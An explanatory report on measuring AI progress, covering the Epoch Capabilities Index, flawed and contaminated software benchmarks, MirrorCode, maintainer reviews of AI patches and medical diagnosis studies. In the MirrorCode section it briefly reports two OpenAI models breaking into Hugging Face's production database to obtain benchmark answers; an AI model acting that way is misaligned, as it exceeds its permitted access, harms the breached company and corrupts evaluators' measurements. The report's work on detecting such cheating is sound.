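A benchmark that models saturate within two years can't show whether progress sped up over a four-year period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period because it combines older, easier benchmarks with newer, harder ones. Epoch AI has used it for several statistical tests of whether progress has accelerated.

### Joining tests that different models took

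Few models have taken all the same tests. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To compare models across the gaps they adapted item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

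expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, often called its discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each further point of capability adds α to the log-odds of its score.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same progress looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

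Suppose an older model took an easy test and a middle one, a newer model took the middle test and a hard one, and all three tests have a slope of 0.1. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 50% | (12%) |
| Newer model | (96%) | 73% | 27% |

The older model scored 50% on the middle test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, and both can be set at 130. The newer model scored 73% on the same test, a log-odds of 1. With a slope of 0.1, that places it 10 points higher, at 140. It scored 27% on the hard test, a log-odds of −1, so that test's difficulty is 150. The same arithmetic puts the easy test at 108. The two models and three tests are now on one scale, although no model took both the easy and the hard test.

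This comparison depends entirely on the middle test. If the newer model's developer had trained it specifically for that test, the estimates of the model's capability and the hard test's difficulty would both be too high. Real data have many such linking tests, and a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how far a model's capability is above or below a test's difficulty.

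Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released about 14 months apart. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts GPT-5 mini about three points above GPT-5 nano. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 mini scored 19% and GPT-5 nano scored 8%.

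Lewis's objection to the assumed S-curve still applies, but anyone who accepts the curve can compare the pace across periods.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This doesn't independently confirm METR's doubling time, because the conversion came from METR's horizons. The index's formula uses neither release dates nor training computation, so it doesn't force the index to rise steadily.

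### Whether one number is enough

A single capability score would be misleading if models that were good at one thing were often bad at another. This was a modest problem in the Rosetta Stone data, where the formula explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Gemini models doing the reverse.

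Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and the differences can be as large as several months of progress. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests.

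A shift in emphasis can mislead a test of acceleration. If companies focus their training more on coding and new benchmarks also test more coding, a combined index can rise faster while other abilities keep improving at the same rate as before.

### Testing curves on later models

Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore used four measures: the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks; and a similar index built from WeirdML version 2.

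The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, so they judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. They then added the next model to the training data, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the typical error over the following six months.

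A single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across the three. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep, so the study found both a jump and a lasting faster pace.

The two-line version had an advantage over its rivals because giving reasoning models their own line was a much easier decision in 2026 than it would have been in mid-2024. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise, because companies expanded reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer over the same few months.

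Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the top-ranked curve. To test how secure the ranking was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out each data point in turn (or, for daily data, each block covering a tenth of the series). Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best. Enough curves met this threshold that Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

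A simple example shows why the curves are so hard to tell apart. If an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for another two, the best-fitting quadratic curve, which has no break, is never more than 1.3 points away from it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a recent record-setting model's score is typically three to six points wide, so a couple of dozen such scores can hardly distinguish the two. Two years after the data end, however, the curves are almost 14 points apart. The study is good evidence against a single straight line but poor evidence about which other curve fits the data.

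### The exception

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. On this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with such tight limits. If so, the faster pace on other measures partly reflects what companies chose to train for.

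The result could also be due to too little data. The WeirdML series has only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes the old pace hard to estimate and a change of pace even harder.

The three measures that accelerated are not independent of one another. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME contest. All three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks a computer can't check. It would like to add other subjects, but few benchmarks outside these two cover a wide enough range of models.

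### Why the published slopes differ

Epoch AI has published two pairs of growth rates for the ECI. For one pair, it fitted a single line with one bend and reported that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024. For the other, based on scores from September 2026, it fitted a separate line to each type of model.

| | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
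| Record-setting models | 17 | 10 non-reasoning, 13 reasoning |
| Slower pace | 8 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster pace | 15 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Change | bend on 8 April 2024 | new line from September 2024 |

The faster rates nearly agree. The slower ones differ mainly because they describe different things. The bent line starts with models such as DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104 in December 2021, and includes the rise to GPT-3.5, which scored 119 three months later. Those early scores are very uncertain, and Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that excluding models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

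The separate lines begin with GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023. Almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than half a point. Starting from a score that was so high for its date makes a line flatter. The non-reasoning line also continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after o1 had overtaken every model on it, so its slope of 6 points a year is not the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but the gap doesn't require a separate cause for the acceleration. On the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning trend in September 2024. If their line is extended backwards, it meets the other one in February 2024. A bent line has to be continuous, so fitting one to a jump in September would tend to put the bend several months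 too early. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024.

Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured a bend over a straight line, by ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had found a similar 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, but largely from the same scores.

That paper also tested its method on artificial data with a known pace of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where there was none, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence. The predictions in the April 2026 study provide such evidence, and they make the case for a real change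 in 2024 much stronger than the bend alone does.

### Releases and the choice of tests

Most of these series have one point for every model that set a record, so a burst of small releases can look like faster progress. The April 2026 study checked for this by using daily values instead, and by keeping only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held. Adjustments like these cannot account for models that companies did not release.

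The records also mix different kinds of product. Five of the 13 on the reasoning line are "Pro" models, which spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above the ordinary GPT-5.5. But this doesn't explain the steeper slope, because the index rose by about 13 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and neither of those is a Pro model.

The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, though nobody had learned anything new. Companies may report only their best results, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and scores from independent leaderboards. That doesn't help if a company has trained its models for the benchmarks themselves. (Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, mostly with internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with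 the public ones.)

Estimates at the top of the scale are the least reliable. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, and "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" suggests that its method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A model that then does fairly well on one is rated too highly until further results correct the estimate.

New results can also shift old scores. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by late October it was at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between Lee's analysis and November.

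On 4 November Epoch AI also changed the statistics behind the index (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new version gives each model a range of plausible scores, from which Epoch AI can calculate, for example, a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. But the new formula can't handle a benchmark score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the results depend on this choice.

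### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models but was "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the institute's standard for its own employees.

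The September trend had put the record at about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the trend line, which would not have reached that score until April 2027. None of the 13 models used to fit the line had been much more than two points away from it, so the gap was unusually large. But the score is only at the edge of the interval, and about one new record in twenty should fall above the interval even if the pace hasn't changed.

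Part of the six-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend line may come from changes in the index. The trend line uses scores from September, while Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from a later calculation, in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had each gained two or three points without any change to the models. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, it was only three or four points above the line. But the two older models could have gained those points from new test results of their own, in which case Fable 5.2 was the full six points above the line.

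A rival company's model has a similar score, which makes a fluke in one model's tests less likely. But two scores from the same month can't show whether the pace has changed. At the old pace of 14 points a year, the record would rise from 174 to 188 by November 2027, and at twice that pace it would reach 202. The gap between these projections should exceed the error in a single score well before then.

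## Software engineering benchmarks

Much of the evidence for faster progress depends on how well programming tests work, because METR's time horizon is based on software tasks and the ECI gives programming tests a lot of weight. SWE-bench, one of the most widely cited of these tests, uses bugs from real software projects. It grades answers automatically, but the projects' maintainers can also judge them and have been much harder to satisfy.

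### How a bug report becomes a test

*SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website for hosting code. Each problem is based on an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a feature) that someone had already resolved with a patch (a set of changes to the code).

The researchers restore the project's repository, its full collection of code, to its state just before the fix. The model gets this code and the text of the issue, and writes its own patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

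One of the shorter problems comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix replaced one symbol in each of two search patterns, so most of the work is finding where to make the change. Other problems require coordinated changes to several files. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set.

Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct patches, some problem descriptions left out necessary details, and some tests failed only because of how the testers had set up the computer. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released them in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

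### From a third to four fifths

Epoch AI ran several models on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent software. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) used Epoch AI's results on 95 of the problems.

| Model | Released | Problems solved, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 (32%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 (63%) |
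| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 (64%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 (66%) |

The highest published scores on the full 500 problems were higher, at 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. Progress seemed to be slowing, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were responsible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable person. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One issue is about making a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch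 fails unless it happens to use that name. In another fifth, the tests covered features that the issue didn't describe. One original patch had fixed three faults, but the issue described only one of them and the tests checked all three.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Even if all the others are sound, a model that relies only on the issue and the code will struggle to score much above 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% was only six points, but it covered about two thirds of the distance to 84%.

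A model can exceed the ceiling if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, over as many as 15 turns per problem, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or the wording of the issue for some problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI's examples don't show how much contamination raised the overall scores, but a small gain near the top was no longer good evidence of better programming.

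OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other companies to do the same. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which uses the same method on longer, more realistic tasks from both public and private repositories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

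Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of them broken. The reviews found the same faults as in Verified, as well as tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

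If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no score could exceed about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Incomplete tests can't explain all of these passes, because the engineers found them in only about 9% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4%. In the remaining cases, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original solution. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in Verified.

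Some of the 57-point rise may therefore have little to do with programming skill, but these faults cannot account for all of it. Even in the worst case, where models failed every broken task at the beginning and passed every one at the end, the best score on the sound tasks would have risen from about 33% to 72%.

### Terminal-Bench and private code

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. An agent gets a command line on an isolated machine and a task such as building old software or configuring a server. Tests then check the state of the machine after the agent finishes.

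Companies usually run agent benchmarks on their own models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warned against comparing the results. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the same week of September 2026. Going by the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie didn't believe this ranking, because the companies had disclosed very little about their agent software, prompts and scoring.

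Specific Labs, an outside tester, got a different order at the top that month. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranks Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 38.8% of its attempts, less than half the record on SWE-bench Pro. Models can't have memorised solutions that were never public, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks may also be harder. There are only ten of them, so one unusual task can shift a score by ten points.

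### Rewriting whole programs

Most of these benchmarks require only a single fix or feature, but Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR and released in June 2026, requires an entire program. The agent gets documentation, example tests, and a copy of an existing program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that produces exactly the same output.

The 25 programs range from small utilities to programming-language interpreters, and each has hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The agents have no internet access, and their work is scored on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded. These precautions matter because models sometimes break the rules. Clark describes in *Import AI 466* how two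 OpenAI models broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a tool for analysing evolutionary trees, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rewrite took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost roughly $10,000 to $80,000 at $120 an hour. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, so they didn't count as solved under the benchmark's strict rule.

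Across all models and runs, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect version, and four more had one that passed over 99% of the tests. The failures included a tool that checks Python code, a mathematics package and a library for verifying the senders of emails. No single model came close to the combined results, and The Decoder reports that the leader, Opus 4.7, scored 56%. Clark reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs such as a calendar.

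These results far exceed the time horizons estimated in the same period. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while even the low estimate for gotree is 80 hours of human work. Agents can complete some tasks well beyond their time horizons, and MirrorCode's tasks suit agents unusually well. Whenever an agent is unsure what its program should do, it can run the original to check, so it can catch and repair its mistakes, and one wrong step need not ruin a long task.

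MirrorCode gives agents a finished program to copy, but few real projects come with one. The benchmark therefore doesn't test deciding what a program should do, which is often a large part of the job. The human times are also estimates. All but three of the programs are now public, so the models may have seen the code during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents had rewritten several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and had failed on some they had memorised. It thinks memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it can't rule out some effect.

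### What maintainers accept

A patch can pass every test and still be one no project would want. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, also care whether a patch is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated features alone.

METR (2025) reported in August that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% (±19 percentage points) of 18 issues. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and considered none ready to use. The issues were large, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of changes.

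The March 2026 study was larger and used real maintainers, four in total, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR paid them by the hour to review 296 patches by the five models in the table above, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, as in their normal work, but METR told them not to object if it lacked new tests.

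METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, perhaps because standards had changed or because different reviewers disagree. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so 100% means that maintainers accepted AI patches as often as the human ones.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, which implies that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

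The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: some didn't fix the problem despite passing the tests, some broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected patches had only stylistic faults, an improvement that a count of accepted patches doesn't capture.

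METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the stylistic faults. The study does show that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

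### Whether the gap is narrowing

If companies had trained their models mainly to pass tests, test scores might have risen faster than real usefulness. In METR's data, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points and METR treats this as weak evidence. When METR included only models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12. On scikit-learn's issues, the gap between test scores and acceptance rates narrowed.

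The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance can widen even when the quality of passing patches stays the same. If maintainers accept half of all passing patches, a model that passes on 30% of problems has 15% accepted, and one that passes on 66% has 33% accepted, so the gap grows from 15 points to 33. Test scores in METR's sample rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of passing patches, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. So up to late 2025, the share of problems solved acceptably seems to have grown at about the same proportional rate as test scores, from a lower base.

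No comparable figures exist for newer models. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, included no repeat of the study.

FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in 2026, tests newer models on whether their patches are good enough to merge into a project. On its hardest level, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% (Hyrax, 2026). Because Cognition chose these problems for their difficulty, the scores can't show whether the gap has changed since METR's study.

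### Proof instead of tests

Tests check a program only on the inputs someone thought to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property on every input. It used to take years of expert work, which few projects could spare.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by feeding programs large amounts of random data.

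OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs that call each library and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these programs into mathematical statements. Claude then proved that the programs never crash from a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved block, on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

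The proofs apply to compiled machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor, and have about 33 lines per instruction. A program called Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of faults that years of random testing had missed. One fault in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

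A library free of memory errors can still return wrong answers, and the proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. In one case Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This was possible because the standard specifies exactly what the code should do. Most software has no such specification, and if a specification is wrong, the proof guarantees the wrong behavior. The faulty tests in SWE-bench illustrate how hard it is to write a correct one.

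The project is striking evidence of speed, but it is hard to place on a trend. The best-known earlier effort, on an operating-system kernel called seL4, took 20 person-years. That effort covered a single program but proved much more about it, so comparing the labor each project took doesn't give a meaningful growth rate.

### Whether software is ahead

The odds of a right answer allow a rough comparison of different tests. The table shows how much those odds grew per seven months. Results on GPQA, the science exam, are corrected for lucky guesses.

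| Test | Period | Rise in score | Odds multiplied by, per seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | May 2024 to February 2026 | 50% to 95.5% | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, METR's sample | June 2024 to September 2025 | 32% to 66% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | eight months | 23% to 80% | 10 |

Growth was slower on one software benchmark than on the science exam, and much faster on the other. The periods differ, and the broken tasks distort both software results. Still, the choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the choice of field. METR also compared time horizons and found doubling times of two to six months for software, mathematics contests and science questions. On Epoch AI's separate indices, GPT-6 Astra is stronger in mathematics than in software, while Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points higher in software than overall. Models have improved very fast at software,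 but there is no good evidence that they have improved faster there than in mathematics or exam-style science.

A computer can check the answers in all of these fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that companies have also deliberately concentrated on them. Models did worse on METR's judgment tasks than on coding, which fits this explanation.

Being able to check work automatically also helps models after training. The agents in MirrorCode could compare their work with the original program, and Claude could check each proof with Rocq, so they could keep correcting their mistakes during very long tasks. This may be why models have managed such extremely long tasks in software, even though their software benchmark scores haven't clearly risen faster than their scores in other checkable fields.

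Automatic grading can't be the whole explanation, however. A computer also grades WeirdML's programming problems, yet progress on them didn't accelerate. If models had improved only at what tests can check, maintainers should have accepted a shrinking share of the patches that passed, but the share stayed about the same. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure.

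Fields where computers can't grade the work also have the fewest long series of benchmark scores. Slower progress in these fields is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it well enough to say how much slower.

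## Studies of medical diagnosis

A computer can mark a model's answers on a medical licensing exam, but doctors must judge its advice to a patient, and only a trial can show whether that advice helps the patient recover sooner. The tests furthest from patients, such as licensing exams, are the easiest to repeat on every new model, so they give the longest series of scores.

### Licensing exams

MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues released in 2020, consists of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. Evaluators usually give four options, and the pass mark is around 60%.

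| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the original study | 2020 | 37% |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | December 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | 90.2% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | November 2024 | 96% |

GPT-4 appears twice in the table, with and without Medprompt, a prompting method that Microsoft researchers used to raise its score by almost nine points. Medprompt showed the model similar questions with worked answers, asked each question several times with the options in a different order, and chose the most common answer. With a correction for lucky guesses, GPT-4's odds of a right answer more than doubled, without any change to the model. The table also mixes specialised models with general ones, since Med-PaLM 2 had extra medical training.

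Models had saturated the exam by the end of 2024. Doctors who rechecked it for Google judged about 7% of the questions unfit for use because the questions lacked information or had a wrong or ambiguous answer. Even if all its errors were on those questions, a model that scores 96% must have matched the official answer on nearly half of them. Some of these matches could be due to luck and others to contamination.

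### Conversations marked by doctors' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, replaces multiple-choice questions with 5,000 conversations about health. The model writes the next reply, and a second model checks it against criteria written for that conversation, such as advising someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and the score is the share of available points earned. OpenAI hired 262 doctors from 60 countries to write and check the criteria.

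GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, from April 2025, scored 60%. GPT-5 reached 67% in August 2025. The 28-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took eight months and comes closest to a visible acceleration in medicine. It coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and the bend in Epoch AI's index roughly does too.

OpenAI also asked doctors to write their own replies. According to The Decoder, o3 and GPT-4.1 outperformed doctors in some of the simulated conversations. In another part of the experiment, doctors edited replies written by models. They improved the replies from September 2024 models, but on average they could not improve those from April 2025 models.

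These scores favor thorough replies, since a long reply can satisfy many criteria. Doctors don't normally write long replies to strangers' messages, so a model can outscore them on this test without being better at diagnosis.

### Diagnosis one step at a time

In both tests, the model receives all its information at the start. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and much of the skill lies in those decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, a benchmark built around this process. It uses 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, which the journal had chosen because they were difficult and instructive.

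Each case starts with a description of two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding around one tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or model being tested can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the questions. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request. At first it answered "Not Available" when the published case didn't mention a test, but participants could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues had it invent a plausible result instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave the diagnosis away.

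Another model, o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least four, which means that treatment would be largely the same. Doctors at Microsoft regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

SDBench also totals the cost of each diagnosis, because otherwise a model could simply order every test. A visit costs $300, however many questions the doctor asks before ordering a test, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023.

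Microsoft's system for this benchmark, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis.

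One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

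### What the doctors were allowed to do

For the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain worked through SDBench using the same text interface as the models. Seventeen were in primary care and four were generalists in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience across the group. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases, spending about 12 minutes on each. They got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%.

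Nori and colleagues did not let the doctors look anything up, because a web search might have found the published case. No generalist would tackle such a case from memory alone, and many would refer the patient to a specialist. The AI's fourfold advantage was therefore over doctors working under a severe handicap.

In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, some doctors could use reference materials, which partly removes the handicap. The system got 83% of the very hard cases right, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Doctors without them scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

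| | 2025 preprint | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases: MAI-DxO | 80% to 85.5%, depending on the setting | 83% (81% in a cheaper setting) |
| Very hard cases: doctors without references | 20% | 22% |
| Very hard cases: doctors with references | – | 36% |
| Typical emergency cases: MAI-DxO | – | 80% |
| Typical emergency cases: doctors | – | 47% |

With access to references, the doctors scored 14 points higher, but the system was still right more than twice as often. Neither version of the test included specialists or teams, who would normally handle these patients. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a model with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital.

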